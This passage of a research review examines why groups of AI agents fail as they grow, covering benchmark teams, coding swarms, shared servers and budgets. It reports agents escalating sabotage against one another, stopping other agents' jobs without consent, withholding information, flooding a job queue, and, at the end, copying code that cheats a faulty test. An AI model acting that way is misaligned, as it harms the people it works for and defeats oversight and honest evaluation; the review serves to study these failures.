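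The rest of the limit arises because agents followed the majority less reliably as groups grew, shown by a fall in β for most of the models. The models did about equally well at simple counting tasks with short and long lists, so an inability to count the labels does not seem to explain the fall. An agent knows nothing about its group except the list in its prompt. If each agent in a group of 1,000 saw a random sample of 29 choices, it would receive the same kind of prompt as an agent in a group of 30, and β should be about the same. The fall in β is therefore better explained by how much each agent has to take in than by headcount. If reading another agent's choice counts as an interaction, this part of the result supports the interaction-density hypothesis. De Marzo and colleagues did not test this explanation directly by giving agents samples.

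More realistic conditions could change these limits. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that De Marzo expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. In the naming game, where agents receive rewards and remember past encounters, most groups agreed at every size.

A group can also fail by agreeing on a bad position. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave agents political and everyday opinions in place of meaningless labels, again showing each agent everyone else's position. Groups that started with a large majority for a view the model disfavoured often kept that view. In one case, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 based on Gemma 3 27B, and the group switched sides. When they removed the stubborn agents, the group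 did not switch back. More capable models also followed the majority more closely, which should help them agree in larger groups but could make a bad agreement harder to undo.

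## Teams of agents on benchmark tasks

Agents in the naming game only had to match words. Benchmarks give agents tasks they can fail, such as fixing a bug or analysing a company's accounts, and score the results. The largest benchmark comparison of single agents and teams, by Kim and colleagues, includes both rival explanations in one regression, as the number of agents and the number of messages per turn.

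### Headcount and messages in one regression

The 2026 version of the study covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025. The models worked on six benchmarks: financial analysis, web research, office tasks, crafting items in Minecraft, fixing real software bugs, and command-line work. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, three agents had no contact, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralized teams, an orchestrator directed three agents that did not talk to one another. In decentralized teams, three agents debated for three rounds. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and allowed some messages between the other agents. One model was unavailable for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

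The regression estimates how the success rate changes with each factor when the others stay the same. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a success rate 4 percentage points higher (coefficient 0.040, p = 0.487). An increase of one standard deviation in message density was associated with a rate about 1 point lower (coefficient −0.013, p = 0.585). Neither result was statistically significant, so neither headcount nor message density predicted success on its own.

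The regression is weak evidence that the number of agents and message density have no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the number of agents runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15. No team in the regression had more than four agents, so it could not detect a problem that starts at twenty. Kim and colleagues used a single value of message density for each arrangement, whatever the model or benchmark, so the regression cannot show whether the teams that exchanged more messages on a given task were the ones that failed.

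A deeper problem is that agent count, message density and four other measures of coordination each appear to have one fixed value per arrangement. Five arrangements provide only four independent differences, too few to estimate six separate coefficients. The paper reports that its predictors did not overlap severely, but that is hard to reconcile with fixed values.

Comparing simpler and fuller versions of the regression avoids some of this difficulty. With only model capability, number of tools and number of agents, the regression explained 36.0% of the variation in results held back from the fit. Adding message density and the other coordination measures raised this to 36.3%. When Kim and colleagues tried the full version on three newer models, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three, at 56%, but these teams scored 39% to 44% and never came first.

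### Why extra agents help on some tasks and hurt on others

The number of agents did matter in combination with how well a single agent performed. The interaction between the two had a coefficient of −0.236 (p = 0.004), which gives

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236b

Here b is the single-agent success rate, in standard deviations above or below its average. Adding agents has no effect when b is 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a single-agent success rate of about 45%. For each standard deviation of extra agents, the formula gives a loss of about 20 points when b is 1 and a gain of about 28 points when b is −1.

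On a financial analysis benchmark, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a centralized team 63.1%. One agent on the team could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. On a Minecraft benchmark, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while the four kinds of team succeeded between 17.0% and 34.6% of the time. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and left the only necessary work to the third.

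These examples suggest that the benefit of a team depends on whether the work divides into separate parts. The 45% threshold may partly reflect which benchmarks happened to have tasks that divide well. On the command-line tasks, single agents scored only 34.4%, below the threshold, yet centralized teams did worse, at 27.8%. On office tasks, single agents scored 62.9%, above the threshold, yet decentralized teams did slightly better, at 66.4%. Still, Kim and colleagues report that the threshold was right for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks.

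The p-value of 0.004 also overstates the statistical support. Results from the same benchmark resemble one another, and when the researchers allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.105. The coefficient that held up best in their checks is the one for the single-agent success rate, which shows that teams tend to do well on tasks where single agents do well. It doesn't show that the benefit of teams shrinks as single agents improve, an effect the researchers call capability saturation and describe as their most robust finding.

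Some of the interaction may be an artefact, because chance alone can make teams look worse where single agents look good. If a single agent gets lucky on a small set of tasks, its success rate is inflated and the team appears to fall short. Bad luck has the opposite effect. This is a real risk with the software and command-line benchmarks, where each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

Even if the interaction is real, it does not show that headcount matters more than contact, because most of the teams with more agents also exchanged more messages. The exception was the independent teams, which had as many agents as the decentralized teams but no contact. They succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the decentralized teams. If contact were simply harmful, the independent teams should have done better. But no agent in an independent team compared the answers, so the gap may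 come from the lack of checking.

### Coordination failures

Because success rates combine many kinds of error, Kim and colleagues also counted coordination failures, such as misread messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents working from different versions of the situation. They do not report how many messages a team exchanged per run, so the message totals in the table are their average number of turns multiplied by their average number of messages per turn. The partner averages follow from each team's layout.

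| Team | Agents | Partners per agent | Turns per run | Messages per turn | Messages per run (calculated) | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 0 | 11.4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Centralized | 4 | 1.5 | 27.7 | 0.39 | 10.8 | 1.8% |
| Decentralized | 3 | 2 | 26.1 | 0.41 | 10.7 | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | 4 | 1.5 to 3 | 44.3 | 0.24 | 10.6 | 12.4% |

The three kinds of team that communicated exchanged almost the same number of messages, about 10.7 per run, but hybrid teams had four to seven times as many coordination failures as the other two. The number of messages therefore cannot explain the difference, and neither can headcount, since centralized and hybrid teams both had four agents. Hybrid runs took about 60% more turns, which gave more opportunities for error, but not enough to explain so large a gap.

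The number of partners fits the failure rates better than the amount of traffic does. Among teams that coordinated, failures were rarest where most agents dealt only with the orchestrator, and most common where agents could deal with both the orchestrator and one another. This gives some support to the interaction-density hypothesis, if density means the number of partners, but the three arrangements also differ in other ways. Kim and colleagues blame the complexity of the hybrid protocol, and an agent that receives instructions from an orchestrator and conflicting suggestions from its peers could fail even with very few partners. The 0% for independent teams is true by definition, because agents that never coordinate cannot fail at coordinating.

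The extra coordination failures did little visible damage. Hybrid teams succeeded on 45.2% of tasks and centralized teams on 46.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Recording both coordination failures and task success made it possible to detect the failures without overstating their effect.

Kim and colleagues also fit a curve relating success, S, to messages per turn, c:

S = 0.73 + 0.28 ln(c)

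The curve gives 48.0% for decentralized teams and 46.6% for centralized teams, both close to the measured rates. For hybrid teams it gives about 33%, 12 points below the measured 45.2%. The curve is based on only three distinct values of c, so a miss this large at one of them makes it a poor guide. The paper also uses hybrid teams to illustrate how additional messages stop helping, although these teams sent fewer messages per turn than the decentralized and centralized teams and about the same number overall.

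Contact between agents clearly added turns. Independent and decentralized teams both had three agents, but the decentralized teams took more than twice as many turns. All the arrangements had about the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per run. A single agent took 7.2 turns and so had about 670 tokens for each, while a hybrid team took 44.3 turns and had about 110. The paper models the growth in turns with a formula based only on the number of agents, which predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. The gap between the two three-agent teams suggests that the actual number would depend heavily on how those ten agents communicated.

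In a separate test with two Gemini models, Kim and colleagues increased the number of agents to nine. In a debating team of nine, each agent has eight partners, whereas in a centralized team only the orchestrator gains partners as the team grows. Performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven agents and then fell, but its centralized teams scaled more steadily, as would be expected if additional partners cause the harm. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, centralized teams also gained little beyond five agents, perhaps because the orchestrator had too much to handle.

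Kim and colleagues based their error categories on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) summarise in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Cemri and colleagues, who created MAST, read more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work and found 14 kinds of failure, which they sorted by cause into three groups. These were design problems, such as unclear roles or missing constraints; problems between agents, such as communication breakdowns or conflicting objectives; and inadequate checking of the results. They attributed 79% of failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the underlying model.

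That figure does not show that contact causes most failures. A vague specification can cause even an agent working alone to fail, so only the failures between agents depend directly on contact. As Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out, the taxonomy does not link kinds of failure to particular team structures, so it cannot show whether more agents or more partners per agent make any kind of failure more common.

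Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also point out that in many comparisons of team structures, one structure may do better because its agents get more documents or longer transcripts. Their own experiment compared five structures on forecasting 100 questions from a prediction market, using the same model, tools and prompt template for each. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two structures.

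### Pooling divided information

In SILO-BENCH, Liu and colleagues divided the data for each of 30 problems among 2 to 100 agents, which had to pool what they knew. The agents used direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, and decided whom to contact. On the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number in a list, one agent could collect everyone's results. Intermediate problems, such as running totals, mainly required agents to pass results to their neighbours. The hardest, such as sorting a list, could require every agent to exchange data with every other.

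The number of possible partners for each agent rose with headcount, from 1 to 99. The paper does not report how many partners agents used, but it gives communication density, the number of messages divided by the number of ordered pairs of agents. Multiplying this by N − 1, where N is the number of agents, gives the average number of messages each agent sent during a run. When an agent reads a shared file, the paper counts that as a message from the file's author.

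| Agents | Messages per agent, DeepSeek-V3.1 (calculated) | Success, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Messages per agent, GPT-OSS-120B (calculated) | Success, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 61.2% | 2.8 | 34.4% |
| 5 | 7.8 | 48.5% | 7.1 | 28.0% |
| 10 | 10.7 | 39.9% | 12.2 | 14.0% |
| 20 | 13.7 | 33.6% | 16.7 | 13.2% |
| 50 | 12.3 | 19.0% | 22.5 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 13.9 | 18.1% | 23.8 | 6.4% |

DeepSeek's success fell by almost half between 20 and 100 agents, while the number of messages per agent barely changed. Headcount may explain the drop, but so may problem size, because the total amount of data also grew fivefold and larger problems are harder even for an agent that has all the data.

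Liu and colleagues partly correct for this by calculating the share of single-agent performance that a team loses. For GPT-OSS-120B on the easiest problems, teams of two lost 15% and teams of 100 lost 50%. On the hardest problems, teams of two lost 49% and teams of 50 or more lost 100%. Coordination therefore reduced performance more as teams grew, beyond the effect of the extra data. But GPT-OSS agents in larger teams also sent more messages and had more possible partners, so the correction does not show which change was responsible. Liu and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

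In the neighbour problems, headcount could matter even if every agent needs only two partners. To compute a running total, agent 100 needs a sum that depends on the 99 agents before it. If each hand-off succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 99 hand-offs succeeds only 37% of the time. DeepSeek's success on these problems fell from 61.7% with two agents to 14.3% with a hundred. However, agents also messaged others outside their immediate neighbourhood, so the number of partners was not fixed at two.

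Many failures came from too little contact. In a sample of DeepSeek logs, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough others in 37% of runs. One agent in a team of 100 contacted only 28 agents and answered 208 when the correct answer was 114. In other runs, agents communicated actively but could not agree. On one checksum problem, 100 agents submitted 12 different answers, and 86 of the agents chose the same one.

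Sending too many messages to one agent also seems to have caused trouble. Liu and colleagues classed an agent as an informal leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. On the hardest problems, no run with such a leader succeeded, compared with a third of the runs without one. The researchers suggest that the volume of data overwhelmed the leader. Averaging message counts across the team could hide such an overload.

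### Ten agents compared with twenty

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a simpler job of sharing information. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four of the 100 pieces of information spread across the group. Agents can see who holds which piece, ask for it, and send copies at no cost. Their instructions are to maximise the group's total revenue. In the main experiment, ten agents work for 20 rounds.

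Gemini 2.5 Pro's "pipeline efficiency" reportedly fell from 99.8% to 73.2% when the group doubled from ten to 20 agents. The paper defines this measure as the share of tasks that agents submit once they have all the information, but the two figures appear to measure different things. For all eight models, the 20-agent figure equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, roughly the number that perfect cooperation would complete. For ten agents, dividing completed tasks by 200 gives 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, exactly the figure listed for those runs in another of the paper's tables.

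On a comparable measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.5% to 73.2%, a loss of about 7 points instead of 27. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 66.0% to 50.9% and o3-mini from 51.4% to 46.8%. DeepSeek-R1 dropped the most, from 42.2% to 20.4%, though its results varied widely between runs. The two weakest models, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, rose by about a point each. Larger groups still usually did worse, but most of the collapse disappears on this measure.

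Each agent's possible partners rose from 9 to 19, but the number it needed probably changed much less. If the 100 pieces start evenly divided, the four pieces for a task are spread across about 3.1 other agents on average in a group of ten and 3.6 in a group of twenty. Gemini agents also sent more messages, about 3.1 per agent per round compared with 2.5.

How agents responded to requests mattered far more than doubling the group. Ten o3 agents completed 17% as many tasks as a perfectly cooperative group. When the researchers made the system answer every request automatically, the figure rose to 95%, although the number of agents and possible partners stayed the same. The agents had often withheld information as a bargaining chip, even though they lost nothing by sharing it. Giving them a small bonus for each piece they shared nearly tripled the number of tasks they completed. Counting requests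 would not show whether a group answers them or bargains over them.

### A peak at sixteen agents

*Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, Shaw's article for NTT Research, reports that groups of AI agents did best with 16 members and worse with 64 or 128. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) describes the experiment behind this claim. Each agent sees a small, random part of a hidden national flag, and the group has to work out the country. In the version that produced the peak at 16, one GPT-4o agent at a time sends its guess to another, which remembers up to eight messages.

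The design is better suited to testing headcount than most because the maximum length of a run grows in proportion to group size, which keeps the limit on exchanges per agent the same at every size. The number of possible partners for each agent still rises, from 3 in a group of 4 to 127 in a group of 128. A run also ends early if the group stays unanimous for five checks in a row, so groups that agree quickly have fewer exchanges per agent.

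Larger groups were less likely to agree on a wrong country and more likely to split. Pavlova and Tanaka count a group as polarized if no answer has 85% support and at least two have 25% each. In one example with the French flag, four agents had too little decisive evidence. Sixteen agreed on France, but 64 split between France and Peru, whose flags both have vertical red and white bands.

Pavlova and Tanaka explain the splits with a model in which some agents see evidence that settles the question for them and then ignore their peers, while the rest copy what they hear. The decisive evidence can be a part of the flag that points to the right country or a part that points to a rival. In the paper's main illustration, each agent has about a 29% chance of seeing decisive evidence for the truth and a 16% chance of seeing decisive evidence for the rival. At those rates, stubborn agents on both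 sides are present in about a third of groups of four, 93% of groups of 16, and practically every group of 64. Neither side can convert the other, and both keep sending the rest of the group conflicting messages.

In this account, headcount matters because a larger group is more likely to contain both kinds of stubborn agent, even if no agent communicates more often. This only partly explains why accuracy peaks at an intermediate group size. If agents are equally likely to copy either answer, the model's average accuracy keeps rising with group size. The model produced a peak only when Pavlova and Tanaka used the balance of evidence they had measured in each run.

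A further test supports the idea that individual agents have less influence in larger groups. Pavlova and Tanaka gave one eighth of the agents in each group a highly informative part of the German flag. After ten rounds, this raised accuracy by about 40 points in groups of 8, but only about 17 in groups of 128.

In groups where every agent could see all the others' current answers, changing the advice on how to use those answers also raised accuracy, from 54% to 81%. Shaw acknowledges that the peak at 16 is specific to this task, model and way of communicating.

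At every group size tested, GPT-4o agents were more accurate after exchanging messages than in their first, isolated guesses, though larger groups improved less. So the decline after 16 agents is also not a collective breakdown in the sense of a failure that members would not show alone.

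## Agents sharing a codebase, a server or a queue

Benchmark teams interact mainly through messages. Agents that share a codebase or a server can also interfere with one another without sending any, and several experiments from 2026 tested the effects of this interference.

### Merging changes in larger swarms

Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents in each swarm shared a forum and one code repository. The researchers compared five Claude models and three sets of instructions, one of which put a single agent in charge as "CEO". The instructions made little difference. Every swarm produced a bad game, so the results concern coordination rather than the quality of the work.

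The merged share is the fraction of pull requests that agents had merged by the end of the run. Code sharing measures how much an agent works in files that other agents also write. For one agent and one file, it is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. An agent's score is the average of this over its files, weighted by the proportion of each file it wrote itself. For example, an agent that wrote 80% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9)/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.28. A swarm's score is the median of its agents' scores.

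The share of pull requests that were merged fell as swarms grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test. At 80 agents, swarms of these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, or 11 to 12 per agent, and closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but they did so by hardly touching one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merged share with relatively high code sharing, though its code sharing was still low in absolute terms.

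Headcount alone cannot explain the failures, because 80 agents based on newer models merged most of their work. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents fit the interaction-density hypothesis well, since they had little contact and fewer conflicts at the same headcount. The Sonnet 5 agents fit it less well, because they had more contact and still merged their changes. In terms of May's stability condition, the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents reduced their number of partners, while the Sonnet 5 agents seem to have reduced the harm from each interaction. If so, a count of interactions could predict failure only among agents that handle interactions about equally well.

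The comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of contact, because both changed together. Opus 4.8 might have merged its changes even if its agents had shared more files. A better experiment would use one model and assign separate files to some swarms and shared files to others. The code-sharing score also omits the number of partners, so an agent that wrote half a file gets the same score whether one other agent or forty wrote the rest.

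*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes scripted tests in which n agents rewrote the same file at the same time and produced n − 1 conflicts. If one change goes in cleanly and all the others conflict with it, the share of changes in conflict rises from 50% with two agents to 97% with 32. Warning the agents did not help, because the warnings arrived after the edits. Scheduling the work in advance kept conflicts at zero for every group size from 2 to 32. Simultaneous editing therefore caused these conflicts, and headcount mattered only when it increased the number of agents editing at once. Because the tests were scripted, they show how conflicts increase with simultaneous edits but not how often real agents would cause them.

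*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) tried merging 747 pairs of pull requests that AI agents had made at around the same time in real GitHub projects. Conflicts arose in 19.8% of pairs from the same coding agent and 41.7% of pairs from different ones. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that that sample deliberately included extra mixed pairs. Within 60 repositories that had both kinds of pair, the rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Mixing agents may therefore not cause the extra conflicts.

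The conflict rate for a single pair is more useful for the hypothesis. If each pair had an independent 19.8% chance of conflict, a change would conflict with at least one other 20% of the time when one other change was open, 48% with three and 89% with ten. On that assumption, eighty agents spread over twenty repositories should have far fewer conflicts than eighty in one. These figures are only an illustration, because real conflicts are not independent and the sample does not represent all of GitHub. But overlap is common in a larger collection of 33,596 agent pull requests, where 79.4% were open at the same time as another.

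### A thousand agents on one proof

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger group of 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, that shared a repository and wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine and its own branch of the code, and all of them used a common database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work.

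Before this, the researchers ran whole teams on a single machine. At about 100 agents, memory, disk space or processing power ran out so often that they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs. The queue model predicts this kind of headcount failure when capacity is fixed. Giving each agent its own machine removed the limit and allowed the team to grow tenfold.

An earlier team of dozens of agents needed 11 days and a researcher's direction to prove the same theorem. The team's first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state. It recovered after moving to a platform that showed which statements still needed proof and kept each statement in a separate file, so agents could work in parallel without editing the same files.

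The 1,000-agent run is strong evidence that a large headcount does not by itself cause collapse. It is weaker evidence for the interaction-density hypothesis, because Martin does not report how many other agents each one interacted with, and no comparison team of 1,000 worked in shared files. The task also suited a large team, because the researchers supplied 59 intermediate milestones and 47 results the earlier team had already proved, so much of the problem was already divided into separate pieces.

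### Three agents with incompatible orders

Small groups can also break down. Three agents that Anthropic told to rewrite one program in different languages shared a server for four hours. They soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they engaged in escalating sabotage. Each agent had only two partners, so a limit on contact would have been no more likely to prevent this than a limit on headcount.

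The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Headcount, instructions and number of partners were the same for every model, so they can't explain the difference.

Once the agents in these episodes start to fight, each hostile act provokes another, so logs of the most violent episodes would probably show the most interactions. Those interactions would be a result of the breakdown as well as a cause of further damage. To tell whether frequent contact caused the breakdown, researchers would have to measure contact before the failure begins, as with Calhoun's animals.

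Contact also made the truces possible. In many successful episodes, the agents left messages explaining their instructions, apologised, and asked a human to decide. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between the three programming languages, and the losers gave up their assignments, though the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed fair but favoured Rust. Cutting communication between these agents would have left them with incompatible orders and no means of settling the dispute.

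More capable models were not reliably more restrained. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models often ended the conflict by force before reaching a truce. An average taken only at the end of an episode would miss this damage.

### Flooded queues and the ratio of capacity to population

In the job-queue experiment, the interference was of a different kind, a flood of requests. Anthropic's agents sent 2.4 million in the run discussed here, or about 20,500 for every job the system accepted. A program that polls 30 times a second sends 108,000 requests an hour, so 22 such programs could send that many in about an hour. A flood this size therefore does not require a large population.

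If each request counts as an interaction with the queue, this result supports the view that how often agents interact matters more than how many there are. But the agents started polling when they had no other way to coordinate, so too little communication between them may have caused the excess requests. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, though whether that works would depend on the model and its instructions.

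Whether a shared resource overloads depends on its capacity as well as the number of requests. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied groups of N agents that repeatedly decided whether to use a resource, which overloaded whenever more than C of them tried. The main experiment used seven agents based on small language models. Agents exchanged no messages and knew neither C nor N. Each saw only how many agents had tried in recent rounds, and its model used these numbers to forecast the next round.

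Let q be the forecast probability that demand will fit within capacity, and let p measure how far an agent follows its forecast, from 0 to 1. The agent tries to use the resource with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If q is 80%, an agent with p = 1 tries 80% of the time and one with p = 0 tries 20% of the time. The agents in the more sophisticated groups used different models and adjusted p as they learned. In some of these groups, agents also joined others with similar values of p.

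In the simplest group, each of the N agents in effect chose at random whether to try to use the resource, with probability C/N. This group overloaded the resource least when C/N was below about 0.5. Above about 0.6, the groups that combined different models with learning almost never overloaded it. Johnson found the same crossover near 0.5 with 11 and 15 agents.

Blocs of agents that acted together explain much of the result. When agents could join others, a group of seven usually split into two blocs of three and a single agent. One bloc was enough to cause an overload when there was room for two agents, but a bloc and the single agent could both fit when there was room for four.

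In the groups with blocs, the average number of agents trying stayed at about three or four even when there was room for more, so these groups avoided overload partly by leaving places empty. The crossover therefore does not show that sophisticated agents use plentiful capacity well. The coin-flippers also had an advantage, because their probability of trying matched the capacity. Seven of them overload the resource in 32% of rounds with room for two and 36% with room for five, according to the binomial formula. They did relatively well under scarcity because the other groups did much worse there.

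The ratio C/N is closer to physical density than to interaction density. It gives the capacity per agent, much as floor area divided by headcount gives the space per animal. Its inverse, N/C, is the number of agents per unit of capacity. Neither depends on how often agents interact, as these invented examples show.

| Arrangement | Capacity per agent (C/N) | Competitors per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 agents share 2 places | 0.29 | 6 |
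| 70 agents share 20 places | 0.29 | 69 |
| 70 agents in ten groups of 7, with 2 places per group | 0.29 | 6 |
| 7 agents share 5 places | 0.71 | 6 |

The number of competitors can rise from 6 to 69 without changing the ratio, which can itself more than double while the number of competitors stays fixed. Headcount can grow tenfold without affecting the ratio if capacity grows too. Space per person mattered little in the student experiments, but capacity per agent matters much more here because the agents need the resource to do their work.

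The comparison with floor space works only if agents make similar demands. In Johnson's game, an agent could take at most one place per round, but in the job queue, one polling program could send as many requests as thousands of agents that waited longer between requests. C/N would therefore not have predicted the flood of requests. Total demand divided by capacity would be a better measure.

Overload rates can vary widely even when the ratio of agents to places is the same. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with larger commercial models. With four agents and two places, the resource overloaded in 72.5% of rounds for the large models and 53.8% for the small ones, compared with an expected 31.25% if the agents had chosen by coin flip. The agents' instructions also gave them different personalities across the runs, so model size may not account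 for the whole gap. In a test with three agents and one place, overload occurred in 25% of rounds when the instructions described the agents as cautious and 89% when the instructions described them as optimistic.

Capacity can also go to waste when there is nearly enough for everyone. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents chose between server A, which could complete six jobs a round, and server B, which could complete two. In one test, nine agents each had one job left, and the best division would have completed eight. All nine saw a record showing that A had recovered from a failure. When agents based on Claude Haiku 5.5 knew that the recovery would last, all nine chose A in each of 24 trials, so six jobs were completed each time and B went unused.

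The researchers then gave each agent a number without saying how to use it. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups completed more jobs when each agent had a different number than when all had the same one. Headcount and capacity stayed the same, and each server's overall share of the agents' choices barely changed. The waste came from similar agents responding in the same way to the same information, as in Anthropic's examples of identical choices.

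Showing agents how many requests each server had received could hurt or help them. In a test without a server failure, 16 agents based on GPT-6 Luna saw these counts and all went to server A. The ten that A rejected all moved to B, and the remaining eight all went back to A. The agents finished sooner when Ezaki and colleagues hid the counts. But when A had failed and its status report was out of date, agents could use the counts to tell that it was working again. In one such test, Haiku agents missed 19.8% of deadlines with the counts and 74.0% without them.

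### Talking and silence over a shared budget

A more direct way to test contact is to keep the group the same and remove its message channel. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) did this with agents that each worked for a different person. In one setting, 4 to 16 agents shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. A single agent that handled everyone's requests achieved 64%. Messages helped, but not enough to make up for dividing the work among agents with different goals.

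In a simulated medical clinic, some models did better when their agents could not message one another. Each of the 17 to 52 callers had a separate agent, and urgent patients could get an appointment only if an agent moved someone else's. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messaging and 69.5% with it, though agents without messaging could still interact through shared patient notes and a calendar. The messaging teams reached 95.3%, without any cut in contact, after receiving new instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending a call.

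Larger teams sharing the token budget also had many agents that did nothing. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. With Sonnet 5, the average number of active agents therefore fell from about 2.6 to 1.6, although the team was four times as large. Teams of different sizes worked on different scenarios, so headcount may not be the only cause. But a team like this can fail with very little interaction, and a measure that counts only active agents would miss the ones that withdrew.

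Paliskara and colleagues also added an agent with no jobs of its own to lead the Claude teams. This raised scores at every team size, although it increased the headcount by one. The leader helped set priorities, which the other agents had failed to do. Some models achieved higher scores by stopping or shrinking other agents' jobs without consent. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, so a high group score can hide conflict.

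### Measuring contact through messages and files

Most of these experiments do not record how often each agent affected the others. The method that Destefanis and Aste published in August 2026 supplies much of that information by turning each run's log of messages, file writes and file reads into a network that links agents to one another and to files. Every link has a time, a size and an estimate of the tokens used, so researchers can calculate several measures of interaction from one log.

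| Measure | Calculation | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per pair | messages from one agent to another, averaged over pairs | how often partners communicate |
| Sustained partners | partners with at least two messages in one direction | lasting contacts, without single greetings |
| Clustering | how often two partners of an agent are also partners of each other | whether contacts form a closed group |
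| Broadcasts | messages to the whole team | contact that a count of named recipients misses |
| File contact | agents that read a file after another agent wrote it | interaction without messages |

The last measure extends the method, which records the reads and writes needed to calculate it. It would be especially useful for the game-building swarms, because it could show how many agents worked on each file and whether changes with more co-authors failed more often.

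When Destefanis and Aste required teams of eight to coordinate through files on the task with a divided specification, direct-message tokens fell from about 10,500 to 1,700 per run, while tokens for reading and writing files roughly doubled. Much of the contact had moved to files, where a message count would have missed it.

The records only slightly support the interaction-density hypothesis. Runs with more messages and more file writes failed more often, while runs with more file reads succeeded more often. Together these patterns explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since agents in trouble have more to discuss.

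One failure depended on where the work was divided. Teams of two and four agents completed an eight-step invoice calculation in nine of ten runs, but teams of eight failed all ten. One step had to pass on the tax without rounding it, and the next had to round every figure once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent owned both steps and could see the whole rule. In teams of eight, the steps went to two agents who each knew half of it. They discussed rounding in every run and sent more messages than the teams of four, but never agreed. Adding agents caused the failure by splitting a decision that one agent had made in the smaller teams. Giving both steps to one of the eight agents might have prevented it.

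The file records need careful sorting. In one set of tests, teams of eight read files an average of 38.8 times per run, but only about 15 of those reads were of the team's own work. When agents open files through typed system commands, no link is recorded. Requests to a server leave no link either, so an experimenter using this method on the job queue would also have to log each agent's requests and the server's capacity.

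## Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent that finds a way to cheat can leave behind code that others copy long after it has stopped work, whereas an agent that floods a server does damage only while it keeps sending requests. Vaid's study of November 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, comes closest to a controlled test of how such copying happens. It consists of 17 experiments on six models, with 20,111 agents if each agent is counted once per round it worked. Vaid wrote down the design, sample size and predicted results of each experiment before running it.

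### What agents saw of one another's work

Each programming problem had one faulty test, and an agent cheated if it wrote code to pass that test. Each agent worked in a private copy of the task, where it could read and write files, run the visible tests and submit its code. An agent that could not complete the task as specified was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so honest solutions were always rejected.

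Agents in a team could not watch one another work. Most of their contact came through a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, usually with its label. Some experiments added a team chat.

Agents working alone rarely cheated, but in teams of 4 and 16, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves. Teams differ from lone agents in other ways too, so Vaid also planted a real cheat in the record and changed one feature of it at a time. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labeled "accepted", and most still copied it when it was labeled "rejected". When an AI reviewer assigned the labels, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had rejected.

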